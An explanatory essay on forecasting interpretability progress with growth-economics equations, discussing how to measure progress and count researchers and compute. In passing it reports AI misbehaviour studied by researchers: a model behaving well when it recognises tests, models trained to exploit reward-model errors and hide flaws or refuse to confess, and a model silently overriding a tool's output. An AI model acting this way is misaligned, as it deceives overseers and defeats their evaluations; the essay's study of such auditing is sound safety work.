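# Forecasting interpretability progress with research production functions

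## What a research production function is, and what interpretability research produces

A research production function is an equation from growth economics that relates a field's rate of progress to the effort going into it and the ideas it already has. Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal activations and weights. Applied to interpretability, the equation addresses two questions: how fast understanding of AI models will grow if research effort grows at a known rate, and whether that is fast enough as the models keep getting more capable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the second question as a race between interpretability and model intelligence (*The Urgency of Interpretability*, April 2025).

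### What interpretability researchers study

A language model is a neural network, which consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. When the model processes a text, each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. The activations carry the information the model has extracted from the text so far, but a person looking at them sees only numbers.

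Early work looked at single neurons, the individual entries in those lists. In image models, researchers found neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels, and they could trace how the car neurons drew on the wheel neurons. Language models were harder to interpret because, as Amodei recounts, most of their neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. Anthropic's researchers adopted superposition as the explanation, meaning that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore turned from neurons to features, which are patterns in the activations that each correspond to one recognisable concept.

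Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Anthropic's researchers used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Features that act on one another to produce an output form a circuit. In Amodei's example, someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

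To build a probe, a researcher picks a concept in advance, such as deception, and trains a simple classifier to detect it in the model's activations. Probes take little compute, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that they detect correlations. A probe that works well does not establish that the model uses the concept when it computes its answer.

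Some newer methods translate activations directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models as a pair. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, so descriptions that leave out information score badly. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The descriptions also helped the researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

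The descriptions can also contain falsehoods, such as the name of a king who appears nowhere in the text. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) presents a method whose outputs can be checked. It trains a language model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction in another model's activations. Anyone can then run that other model on the texts and check whether they activate the direction. The texts activated 89% of the sparse-autoencoder features that Feng held out for testing.

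Researchers disagree about what the basic parts of a network are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the original evidence for superposition and that ordinary neurons are mostly interpretable. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

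Those two percentages come from different models, tools and standards for what counts as one job, so they don't support an estimate of a growth rate. In another of Cammarata's results, the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, had almost no readable neurons. After some ordinary changes to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the layer's neurons were easy to read. A forecast of research progress has to distinguish changes like this, which make a network easier to understand, from improvements in researchers' ability to understand networks.

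### Two aims, two forecasts

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting behaviour and achieving other practical goals are two rather different research programmes.

The first programme is full reverse-engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, work out what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test those descriptions. Success would let them predict how a model will behave in untried situations. The second programme answers particular safety questions, with only as much understanding as each question needs. Nanda, Engels and colleagues take this second approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Anthropic's team now largely does too, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability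 team priorities update* (2026).

Nanda and colleagues use a case that shows how little understanding of a model can be enough. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated, the measured rate rose to about 8%. They needed only this direction and did not have to explain the rest of the network.

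The two aims require different calculations from a forecaster. The target for full reverse-engineering is about as large as the model itself. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million features would be at most about 3% of the total. If the count grew by 20% a year, an illustrative rate, the 33-fold increase to a billion would take about 19 years, and longer for a larger model. This estimate is crude and leaves out circuits.

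A particular safety question instead has a threshold, which a method meets if it detects the problem reliably enough for people to act on the result. Partial knowledge may be enough to cross the threshold early, but the field may also fall back below it when the old method fails on a new model. Interpretability could therefore well be decades from the first aim and already useful for the second, so a forecast is hard to interpret unless it specifies which aim it is about.

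### The basic equation

The equation goes back to the economist Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to progress in AI algorithms. With interpretability knowledge as the stock, it reads:

dI/dt = θ R^λ I^(1−β)

- I is the stock of interpretability knowledge: how much a fixed effort can explain with current methods, in whatever unit the forecaster has chosen.
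- dI/dt is the current rate of progress, meaning the amount by which the stock is rising per year.
- R is research effort: researchers, experimental compute and AI research labour combined into one quantity.
- θ (theta) is a constant that converts units of effort into units of knowledge.
- λ (lambda) measures how strongly current progress responds to current effort.
- β (beta) measures how quickly further progress gets harder as the stock grows.

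The exponents in this equation are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more research effort raises the rate of progress by 0.5%, then λ, the elasticity of progress with respect to effort, is 0.5.

With λ at 0.5, doubling research effort multiplies the current rate of progress by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and doubling the rate would take four times the effort. The value 0.5 is illustrative, but λ is likely to be below 1 because researchers who work in parallel sometimes duplicate each other's work. In interpretability, for example, Amodei says that Anthropic and others arrived at sparse autoencoders for language models in parallel. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Chalnev independently developed a closely related method while they were working on theirs. Such duplication has some value as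 confirmation, but it adds only one discovery to the stock.

The term I^(1−β) represents how past work affects present work. Past work can help, because new results often build on old ones. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. The improved version also adopts a refinement from another tool, the R-lens. But a field also tends to solve its easier problems first, which leaves harder ones for later. When β is between 0 and 1, a larger stock of past results still speeds up discovery, but less than proportionately. When β is above 1, each addition to the stock makes the next one slower to find.

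Jones was modifying a model that Paul Romer published in 1990. In the notation used here, Romer's model sets λ = 1 and β = 0, so constant effort yields constant percentage growth for ever, and doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. Jones argued that this last prediction, the "scale effect", did not fit how industrialised economies had grown.

The choice of β greatly changes a forecast. Suppose effort stays constant and the stock initially grows at 20% a year. Under Romer's assumption, it doubles about every three and a half years, indefinitely. If β = 1, the first doubling takes five years, the second ten and the third twenty. Doubling takes longer each time because researchers add the same amount every year to a growing stock, not because they become less productive.

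In the fields that economists have studied, from agriculture to semiconductors, the evidence is against Romer's assumption. As Cunningham and colleagues note, the elasticity of new ideas with respect to old ones (1 − β in this notation) is well below 1 in those fields, so steady growth has required ever more research effort. Interpretability has no established estimate. Its elasticity might well be different, since the field is young and its methods change quickly, but that is a guess.

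### From growing effort to growing knowledge

The equation gives progress in units per year. Dividing both sides by I turns it into a growth rate:

(dI/dt) / I = θ R^λ / I^β

Suppose that effort grows at a steady rate and that β is positive. The numerator on the right rises as effort grows, and the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates. If the numerator rises faster, the growth of knowledge speeds up, which makes the denominator rise faster too. If the denominator rises faster, the growth of knowledge slows. The growth rate of knowledge settles where the numerator and denominator rise at the same rate, which happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of knowledge. In the long run, knowledge grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r.

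With illustrative values of λ = 0.5 and β = 1, r is 0.5, so effort that grows by 40% a year would eventually produce knowledge that grows by 20% a year. A single doubling of effort, which a large one-off grant programme might bring about, immediately multiplies the rate of progress by 1.41. It eventually leaves the stock of knowledge about 41% higher than it would have been, but it does not change the long-run growth rate, which depends on how fast effort keeps growing.

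A young field whose effort has just jumped may take years to approach its long-run rate, and the years that matter for AI safety may be over by then. For short horizons, it is safer to run the full equation forward from the present than to rely on r alone.

### What a forecast of this kind can offer

A forecast based on a research production function cannot predict the arrival of a particular idea. It treats progress as smooth, but sparse autoencoders allowed progress on a problem that, according to Amodei, had blocked the field for a while. The forecast also needs a unit of output, which is easier to find for algorithms than for interpretability, where there is no agreed unit. Cunningham and colleagues can measure algorithmic efficiency by the training needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and by one such measure that amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

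The main advantage of forecasting with a research production function is that its assumptions are explicit. Two people who disagree about whether interpretability will mature in time can find out whether they disagree about the growth of effort, the return to it, or the amount of understanding that would be enough. They can also see how much the disagreement matters. For example, if effort grows at a continuously compounded 40% a year and r could be anything from 0.25 to 1, then over five years of long-run growth the stock rises by a factor of between 1.6 and 7.4. The range is wide because so little has been measured, but the forecast can still be proved wrong, since it specifies a quantity, a date and an interval.

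A forecaster would take these steps, in this order:

1. Decide which of the two aims the forecast is about, and choose a unit in which to measure progress towards it.
2. Count the researchers, compute and money that go into the work, now and in past years.
3. Estimate λ and β from the field's own history, or borrow values from other fields and label them as borrowed.
4. Decide how the inputs combine, and in particular whether more compute can make up for a shortage of researchers.
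5. Add the research labour that AI systems supply, which grows as the systems improve.
6. Estimate how much more knowledge it takes to understand a stronger model.
7. Run the equation forward over a range of values and compare the growth of knowledge with the growth of what is needed.
8. Test the result against earlier predictions about the field.
9. Change the inputs to see what more funding, or slower capability research, would do.

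## Choosing a measure of interpretability progress

To estimate anything with the basic equation, a forecaster needs measurements of I, the stock of interpretability knowledge, over as many years as possible. Economists who study AI algorithms have a series like this for their own subject. Interpretability researchers publish many measurements but rarely repeat the same one from year to year.

### What a usable series needs

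A measure of interpretability progress has to use the same task throughout. If researchers explain how a model finds rhymes in one year and why it deceives users in the next, the change in their results reflects both better tools and a different problem. The measurements also have to be comparable across years and models, or better results on a network that is easier to interpret will be mistaken for research progress.

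Growth rates also require a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so that 20 units are twice as much as 10. Hours are on a ratio scale, but ratings usually aren't. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's researchers used a rubric to score neurons out of 14, and the median neuron got 0. A rise from 0 to 4 on that rubric has no growth rate, and a neuron that scores 8 is not twice as well understood as one that scores 4.

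Finally, the measure should rise only when researchers get better at whatever they want the knowledge for. Many current measures don't meet this requirement.

### Why the unit matters

Two forecasters can agree on every fact about the field and still report different returns to research. Suppose one measures the stock as I and the other as J = I². Whenever I doubles, J quadruples, so J always grows at twice the rate of I. Substituting J into the basic equation gives:

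dJ/dt = 2I × dI/dt = 2θ R^λ I^(2−β) = 2θ R^λ J^(1−β/2)

The exponent on effort is still λ, but β/2 has replaced β, so the return to research, r = λ/β, has doubled even though no researcher has become more productive.

This is harmless if the forecaster states the target in the same unit. The target depends on the difficulty elasticity δ, the percentage rise in the knowledge needed when the effective compute of the model under study rises by 1%. (Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.) Switching from I to J doubles δ too. Suppose effort grows at 40% a year and effective compute at 100%, with r = 0.5 and δ = 0.25 when knowledge is measured as I, and all rates continuously compounded. Knowledge then grows at 20% a year and the knowledge needed at 25%, so the field falls behind. With J, the rates are 40% and 50%, and the field still falls behind. But a forecaster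 who took r from a study that used J and δ from one that used I would compare 40% with 25% and wrongly conclude that the field was pulling ahead.

Scores with a ceiling cause a similar problem. A score of 90% can rise by only 11% of its value, so a forecaster who fitted the equation to it would find progress slowing sharply and might mistakenly attribute this to a high β. Even below the ceiling, the growth rate depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that turns activations into text and back, for Claude Opus 4.6. During training, the autoencoder's accuracy on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%, which means successes grew by less than 4% while errors fell by 18%.

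Converting the score into expert hours per success gives a better measure. If an attempt takes an expert h hours, a fraction p of attempts succeed, and the expert can tell which ones did, a verified explanation takes h/p expert hours on average. The reciprocal, p/h, is the number of verified explanations per expert hour, which fits the definition of I as how much a fixed effort can explain. It has no ceiling, because h can keep falling once p reaches 1. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If an expert fails on a model for the same reason every time, more attempts won't help.

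### Paper counts and reconstruction error

Papers are easy to count and offer the longest series. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites work on readable neurons going back to 2012. But a paper count measures activity, so it rises when the field hires, whether or not anyone understands more. Authors can inflate it by splitting one result into several papers, and it never falls when a popular method disappoints. Every paper on sparse autoencoders would have raised the count during the year and a half when, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they were the field's hot topic but few studies compared them rigorously with standard baselines.

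Reconstruction error is the part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild from its features, so it at least measures a property of the tool. Data for language models start in about 2023. Researchers usually report the error by substituting the rebuilt activations for the real ones and recording how much the model's loss rises, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word. This is misleading because, as Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq therefore converted the damage into training compute. With one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted at a single layer, a model typically predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Lost compute is a ratio scale, although Nanda replied in the same thread that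 the right curve for the conversion is hard to find.

Reconstruction can also improve without any gain in understanding. A larger dictionary usually lowers the error. In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. A better starting point for training fixed this, but the rate of false claims still stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved, and the writing got worse. Of the three Claude models they studied, Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction score but the most informative descriptions on four of five tests, though the models differ too much for a clean comparison.

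In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful.

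A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, a detector fitted the training data and handled similar prompts, but it did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information needed for the task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) similarly found that combining autoencoders with simple methods gave no consistent advantage over the simple methods alone.

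This and parallel work led Smith's team to move away from basic research on sparse autoencoders. The test doesn't settle whether the features are real. Smith and colleagues had expected a detector built on a few meaningful features to generalise better, but they later became less confident of that argument. If it is wrong, even a perfect dictionary might perform worse than a probe. The features did help the team find accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless training prompts. But a forecaster who measured progress by reconstruction error would have had no warning of these results.

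### The share of neurons that people can read

The share of a network's neurons or features that have a short, clear description seems closer to what people mean by understanding. It has also changed the most in recent years, rising from about 1.7% to Cammarata's roughly 90%. Taken at face value, these figures mean the share more than tripled each year on average between 2023 and 2026.

Part of the rise comes from a new definition. Cammarata separates positive from negative activations and allows a neuron's main job to have small related offshoots. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough guide and acknowledges that it depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". The choice of definition can change how many jobs a neuron appears to have. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama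 model that adds the name "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the Gospel writer John. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by what makes it fire, but one if judged by what it adds to the output. Judged by output, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

Some of the rise does seem to be progress. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. This would be new knowledge about an unchanged network, provided that "V shape" predicts the neuron's response to new images better than "cats and cars" does. In a language model, an automated tool had attributed unrelated functions to a neuron for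 the *Titanic* because the tool examined only the preceding text. The neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

The rise therefore comes partly from progress, partly from redefinition, and partly from newer architectures that are easier to read. The published figures don't show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers would have to apply the 2023 tools and the 2026 tools to models from both years and score all four combinations by the same rule.

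Researchers also haven't agreed on what the share should be a fraction of. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since someone can describe most neurons one at a time without knowing what they compute together. In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

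Averages can also mislead. Smith and colleagues note that the usual average over randomly chosen autoencoder features counts a rarely active feature as much as one that is always active, so a dictionary can score well even if its most active features are hard to interpret. They suggest weighting features by how often they are active. The choice of texts matters too, and is central to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Cammarata's company, Goodfire. The share of neurons a model needs can also fall while the number to be explained grows. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token, a word or piece of a word, to hold its rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about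 14,000 to 286,000.

Goodfire's follow-up uses a stricter test by checking whether a description predicts anything. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random passage with 95% accuracy. This comparison is fairly easy, since most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Such results could form a time series if researchers kept the model, texts and scoring fixed, but so far they cover only one year.

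### Hours needed to explain one behaviour

The time taken to explain a model's behaviour is the measure closest to the quantity in the equation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case that would make a good test item. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The output of the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. The researchers then traced the causes of the model's output with a separate method, which supported this explanation. The hours between noticing the behaviour and confirming the explanation would be one data point.

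The hours have to include the computing time the tools use, because counting only the researcher's time would make compute-heavy methods look better than they are. For example, the main stage of training a natural language autoencoder for the open model Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. The trained system also writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, which makes it impractical to use it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

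Researchers could game this measure by picking easy behaviours or by stopping at a plausible explanation. To prevent this, someone else should choose the behaviours, and the explanation should have to predict what the model does on new inputs. There is no historical series for this measure because papers seldom report how long the work took.

### Finding a planted flaw

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group, or an AI agent, tries to find it. The answer can be checked because the first group knows what the flaw is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model that exploited errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Three teams found this hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques.

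In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested AI auditors on that model. Its makers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 supposed biases in reward models, then taught it to exploit 47 of them while hiding that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model had learned that its habits exploited reward-model errors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools.

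That works out at about seven or eight runs per success instead of more than 33, at least a fourfold reduction. This is some of the best evidence that a new interpretability method has reduced the work needed for a practical task. But when auditors could search only the pretraining data, they often found the invented study almost at once, and the autoencoders gave them no benefit. When they could also search the data from later training, they mostly looked there, and the autoencoders raised their success rate. The autoencoders did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. The result also depended on the choice of layer, which earlier work on the same model had informed. Autoencoders trained on a later layer did not surface reward models at all.

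These two experiments also show how easily a change in method can make results hard to compare over time. The target was the same in both, but the auditors changed from human teams to AI agents and their access to training data also changed, so the fall from three successes out of four in 2025 to at most 15% in 2026 does not show that interpretability got worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their results are not directly comparable even with an earlier experiment that used AI auditors, because the auditor model and its software were different. They also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open copy of the flawed model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which makes it easier for outside researchers to keep the target fixed.

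However, a single target is a weak benchmark. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56 target models, each with one of 14 flaws, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties. The researchers implanted each flaw with either examples of the behaviour or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per run.

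| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the flaw | Runs per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 2.8 |
| Plain text completion, with a second model writing prompts | 58.0% | 1.7 |
| Generating the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% | 1.9 |
| Supplying the start of the reply, with the same help | 51.6% | 1.9 |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% | 4.5 |

Only the last of these tools works on the model's internals, and it made the auditor worse. On the easiest group of targets, five tools of this kind together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they gave little or no benefit on models trained with examples of the behaviour. The auditor sometimes ignored a tool, mistook noise for evidence or failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis, so tools that did well in isolation often added nothing to an investigation. A rising audit score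 may therefore have nothing to do with interpretability, so the forecaster's benchmark has to measure how much the interpretability tools add to what an auditor can find by chatting with the model.

AuditBench also partly makes up for the short history of auditing, which began only in 2025, because researchers can run older tools on the same targets. Neither the logit lens (2020), which reads word predictions from a model's middle layers, nor sparse autoencoders for language models (2023) helped much. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, were published under that name in 2026 and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 flaws. That hints at progress, but a steering method based on techniques from 2024 did equally well.

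Auditing benchmarks can be gamed too. Developers can tune their tools to the known flaws, and an auditor allowed ten guesses can make some of them vague. The answers may also leak into training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it had not learned about the 2025 paper, but later models may well have. Planted flaws could also be easier to find than natural ones.

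### Separating interpretability from general capability

A broader objection is that safety scores may rise simply because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this on dozens of models. It combined 12 standard capability tests into a single score for each model and calculated how closely safety benchmarks correlated with that score. MT-Bench, which rates how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7%, higher than the 67.5% average among the capability tests. A lab could therefore improve its safety score by training a larger model and present the result as safety research.

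One answer is that the improvement can be real despite the correlation. If smarter auditors find more flaws, people learn more about their models. But the forecaster still has to assign the improvement to the right variable. A smarter AI auditor adds to research effort, R, while a better tool adds to the stock of knowledge, I. Counting the smarter auditor in both variables would exaggerate progress.

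Changing one at a time separates the effect of the tools from the effect of the auditor. Suppose a 2025 auditor finds the flaw in 10% of runs with 2025 tools and 15% with 2026 tools, while a 2026 auditor finds it in 30% and 45%. Together, the new auditor and new tools reduce the average number of runs needed per success by a factor of 4.5. The tools account for a factor of 1.5 and the auditor for a factor of 3, and only the tools' factor belongs in I.

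Natural language autoencoders complicate this because the model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model under study, so a stronger target may come with a stronger interpreter. Applying each year's method to the same older target avoids the problem. It would also be sensible to calculate Ren and colleagues' correlation across a range of targets, though they caution that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

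### A primary measure and a cross-check

For forecasts about particular safety questions, the best primary measure is expert hours per verified explanation on a fixed panel of models with planted flaws. The stock I is the reciprocal of this measure. The models should be open-weight, so that no company can withdraw them, and their flaws should come from several training methods. The questions should be ones that auditors almost never answer through chat alone, so that success depends on examining the model's internals. An explanation would count as verified if it identified the planted cause and predicted the model's behaviour on new prompts.

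The same auditors, or others of similar skill, should use each year's tools, with compute costs converted into hours. Some flaws will go unexplained, so the organisers can't calculate an average time and should instead record the hours it takes to explain half the flaws in the panel. When the answers become too well known, the organisers can bring in a new panel and run the same tools on both for one year. If the new panel takes twice as long, they halve its times to continue the old series. Running older tools on the panel would also give the series a few data points from before it began.

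The cross-check should be a measure that doesn't involve planted flaws. It could be the cost of describing neurons well enough to repair 73% of the damage from switching them off, the level that Tigges and colleagues reached, measured every year on the same model and texts. If audits get cheaper while this cost stays flat, researchers have probably become good at finding planted flaws without getting much better at understanding models. A forecast about full reverse-engineering should instead use the description cost as the main measure and the audit cost as the cross-check, because an auditor can find every planted flaw in a model without being able to explain most of what the model does.

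## Counting the researchers, compute and money that go in

The basic equation also needs a yearly series for R, the researchers, compute and AI labour behind the output.

A forecast depends more on the growth of R than on its level. If a survey misses half of all interpretability researchers every year, the constant θ absorbs the error and the measured growth rate is still correct. If it misses half of them one year and a third the next, the field appears to grow by a third even if nobody has joined. A rough count that follows the same rules every year is therefore more useful than a careful one whose rules change.

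### Researchers

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on that agenda, with two half-time people counting as one. The agenda concerns particular safety questions, so a forecast about full reverse-engineering would need a different count.

The boundary is loose. The names listed beside the estimate include Dario Amodei, who runs a large company, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Counting authors doesn't solve the problem. Three of the papers that the review lists for this agenda have 48 author credits in total, shared by 47 people because Neel Nanda has two. That happens to fall within the range of 30 to 60, but 35 of the credits come from one paper, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, and credits don't measure whether someone spent a year on the work or a week.

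Teams can also change agenda without changing size. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from basic research on sparse autoencoders, its total effort may have stayed the same, but a survey that sorts people by agenda would have shown fewer people in one category and more in another. Forecasters should therefore count the whole field before dividing it by aim.

A range as wide as 30 to 60 makes growth hard to estimate. If next year's survey gave 40 to 80, the midpoint would have risen by 33%, but the true change could be anything from a fall of a third (60 to 40) to a rise of 167% (30 to 80). The surveyors could narrow the range of possible growth by estimating both years at once, under the same definition.

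Other records can supplement a survey, though each has its own bias. Archived team pages are dated, but they often leave out contractors and people who work on interpretability within a general safety team. Publication databases go back furthest, but they lag behind hiring, and their author counts can rise just because papers list more authors. Training programmes publish cohorts, which measure how many people enter the field each year, but a forecaster also needs to know how many stay and how many existing researchers leave to estimate the headcount.

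The same person may well appear in all of these records, as a former trainee, an author and a member of staff, so adding the totals can count that person three times. It is safer to keep one list with a row for each person in each year and a column for the fraction of their time spent on interpretability.

The overlap between records also helps to estimate how many people are missing from all of them. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose team pages list 60 people, recent papers list 80, and 30 appear in both, for a total of 110 different people. Half of the people on the team pages also appear in the papers. If the sources are independent, the papers probably cover half of the field too, so the field would number about 160. But people on well-known teams probably publish more, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

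Headcounts also need adjusting for experience, especially in a young field that grows mainly by training newcomers. If 50 trainees join 100 established researchers, and each trainee contributes 0.4 times as much as an established researcher (an illustrative figure), the headcount grows by 50% but effective labour grows by only 20%. Economists often use relative wages as the weights.

### Compute inside the laboratories

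Compute is easier to define than labour, but most of the records are private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's AI research its own models perform, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

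From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article puts the safety share of AI-based research and development that week at about 12%. Neither figure separates interpretability from other safety research.

Interpretability's share could be higher than 6%, because Anthropic left out work that advances both safety and capabilities, and some interpretability may be in the other 94%. For example, the use of natural language autoencoders to find faulty training data for Claude Opus 4.6 could be counted in either part. According to IT之家, Anthropic also cautioned that the share doesn't measure its total investment in safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. A small share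 of compute could therefore support a large team of researchers.

One week's figures show which numbers the forecaster needs, but not how fast they are growing. A company's interpretability compute is its total compute, multiplied by the share used for research and development, the share of that used for safety, and the share of safety compute used for interpretability. The growth of this product is easiest to calculate with log growth rates, which add when the quantities multiply. A log growth rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of this year's amount to last year's, so a doubling is 0.69 and a halving is −0.69. If total compute quadruples (1.39) while the safety share falls from 6% to 3% (−0.69), and the other shares stay the same, interpretability compute grows at 0.69, which means it doubles even though the safety share has halved.

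Other companies' disclosures are harder to use. The section headings of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cover coding agents, experiments and the pacing of model development, but not the allocation of compute. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the extra compute for its new safety monitoring at about 20%. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because monitoring is part of running models, and Anthropic excluded the compute for its own safety classifiers from its research share. A forecaster who put both numbers in one series would find a large difference in safety research that came only from the definitions.

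Outsiders sometimes see more than companies publish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and reviewed data on training compute and staffing, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. An auditor could probably publish the growth rate of interpretability staff and compute without revealing much about model training, since the equation doesn't need the amounts.

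Several writers have proposed regular disclosures for a different purpose, to let companies show they are slowing capability research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggests that third-party auditors check how companies divide compute among uses such as AI research and development, safety research and serving customers. Interpretability isn't one of these categories.

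Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more detailed scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log the chip-hours used by every job, convert different chips into a common unit such as the Nvidia H100, sort the jobs into capability and other work, and estimate how much compute stood idle. They would disclose the results, perhaps every two weeks, and describe a random sample of about 30 projects outside capability research, chosen in proportion to their compute.

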